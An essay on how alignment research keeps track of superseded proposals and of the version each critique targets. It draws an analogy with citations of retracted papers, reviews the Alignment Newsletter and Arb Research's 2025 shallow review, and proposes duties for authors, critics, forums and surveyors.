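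Teixeira da Silva, Dobránszki and Bornemann-Cimenti (2016), in *Citing retracted papers has a negative domino effect on science*, hold researchers, editorial teams and publishers all responsible for preventing citations of retracted papers. All three can help, but when people share a duty without dividing it, each has some reason to leave it to the others. For example, an author may expect the editor to catch a retracted reference, while the editor assumes that the author has checked.

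The comparison with alignment proposals is imperfect because journals mostly retract papers for serious error or fraud, while a superseded proposal is not necessarily wrong. Its authors may have found something better, run out of money or become interested in another problem, and someone else may have good reason to take it up again. Citing it without a warning can be appropriate, for example in a history of the field. A high rate of unmarked citations would therefore be less worrying for old versions of debate than for fraudulent drug trials.

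The reason for a change matters for both retractions and proposals. Schneider told the Illinois News Bureau that about 10% of retraction notices give no reason, and that the reasons given are often very vague. Knowing why a proposal changed helps readers judge the old objections to it. If the authors dropped it because of a flaw, anyone who wants to revive it should study that flaw first. If they simply moved on, the objections may never have been tested.

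Retractions are also easier to identify than superseded proposals, because a journal issues a dated notice that databases can attach to the paper's record. If most authors who cite a retracted paper still don't mention the retraction, a remark in a comment thread that a proposal has changed is unlikely to work better. However, alignment is a much smaller field, and authors often correct their critics in person.

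### What surveys of the field record

Regular digests can help people keep up with changes. The researcher Rohin Shah started the *Alignment Newsletter* in 2018. It summarised new work, at first every week, and kept Shah's opinions separate from the summaries. Each issue had a date, so readers could see how old a summary was. But a digest covers new work, so its old entries stay unmarked when a proposal changes. It also depends on a few people having time to write it, and by 2022 new issues had become rare.

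A yearly survey can revisit the same agendas. The latest edition from Arb Research, *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, covers the year to 30 November 2025 and has about 800 links, compared with roughly 300 the year before. The compilers spent about two hours on each of some 70 agendas, or around 140 hours in total. They moved agendas known to be inactive to a "graveyard". They asked the people involved in most of the agendas that seemed quiet whether the survey had missed anything. They also asked 50 specialists for a quick review of their own areas.

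This is close to the register readers need, but it has gaps. IDA has no heading of its own, even in the graveyard, so readers can't tell whether the compilers thought it was abandoned, dormant or part of something else. The compilers warn that the omission of a paper or researcher isn't strong evidence about relevance.

The lists of critiques are harder to use, because they rarely show which version each critique addresses. For debate, the only critique listed is *The limits of AI safety via debate*, from 2022. The work listed beside it includes prover-estimator debate, from 2025. The critique predates both the 2023 and 2025 protocols, so it must address an earlier version. It may still be useful, but readers have to work out which of its objections still apply. The list also leaves out Barnes's 2025 comment on fragile arguments, which addressed the newest protocol at the time.

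Someone searching for objections to ELK could easily look in the wrong place. Under "Extracting latent knowledge", Arb Research mostly lists experimental attempts to read hidden information from existing language models. The one critique there, *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*, is about detecting deception, whereas ARC wants models to report facts such as whether the diamond is in the vault. Matolcsi's critique, which addresses ARC's agenda as it stood in 2025, appears with ARC's recent work under a separate heading, "Heuristic explanations". The compilers list it among the agenda's own outputs, so a hurried reader might think ARC had published it.

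The compilers write that technical critiques are somewhat rare and that their coverage of them is probably "severely lacking". They looked for critiques by following links between forum posts, searching citations and searching manually. The first two methods probably favour older critiques, which have had more time to collect links and citations.

They also made at least one mistake that only an insider was likely to catch quickly. A commenter describing the work of AE Studio, a company covered in the survey, reported that a critique listed against it didn't seem to exist. Its link was a placeholder, apparently generated by a language model. The titles of three of the company's own outputs also appeared to be invented, though their links were correct. The compilers had used language models to collect and sort material, then reviewed the results by hand. Newer models make fewer mistakes of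 this kind, but such errors are still a good reason to let researchers check entries about their own work.

The critique listed for "Asymptotic guarantees", an agenda that aims to prove that a safety process would work given enough resources, is one that the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team included in its own research agenda. Having authors criticise their own proposals is a better method, because their objections will almost certainly address the right version. But authors may overlook the most damaging objections, so readers still need outside critics.

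The compilers have said they are thinking of updating the survey continuously instead of once a year. This would shorten the delay, but readers would still not know what each critique was aimed at unless someone added this.

### A division of duties

The three principles conflict less if each applies to a different job. People who change position should record the change, people who make claims should check the record, and whoever runs the page should make recording easy.

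- Authors should add a dated sentence to the top of an old proposal when they stop working on it or drop a premise that its case depends on. They should say whether they found a flaw, found something better or moved on for other reasons. They don't have to report every passing doubt.
- Critics should name their target and say when they last checked for changes. If they find no notice, they may treat the published version as the author's position. Defenders who call an objection outdated should name the later version and the premise that changed.
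- Forums and publishers should provide a field for the proposal's status and show it on every copy they control. While a page still attracts readers, they should ask its author every year or two whether it is current. If the author doesn't answer, the page can show when they last confirmed it, and the forum doesn't have to judge the content.
- Surveyors and teachers should date each entry and note which version each critique addresses. At five minutes an entry, this would add about six hours to a survey of 70 agendas.

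If critics can rely on the published version, authors have a reason to keep it up to date, because otherwise they will keep receiving objections to ideas they have dropped. Critics also don't have to search every comment thread.

The strongest objection is that these duties fall most heavily on the most open researchers. Someone who publishes twenty half-finished ideas has twenty pages to maintain, while someone who keeps their ideas in private documents has none, and someone who writes vaguely enough may never have to admit that anything has changed. Christiano published code that he described as unsafe, and he paid people to criticise his work. If every post had come with a promise to maintain it, he might have published fewer, and critics would have had much less to work with. That could easily harm the field more than outdated pages do.

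Requiring only one sentence from authors, and only on pages that people still read, partly answers this. Readers can also discourage vagueness by giving less credit to proposals that are too vague to pin down. But the IDA series shows that little can be expected of goodwill alone. The job there was just as small, Christiano had already written the answer, and someone had offered to help, yet the page was still the same five years later. A regular reminder from the forum would not depend on anyone's memory, though a busy author could ignore that too.
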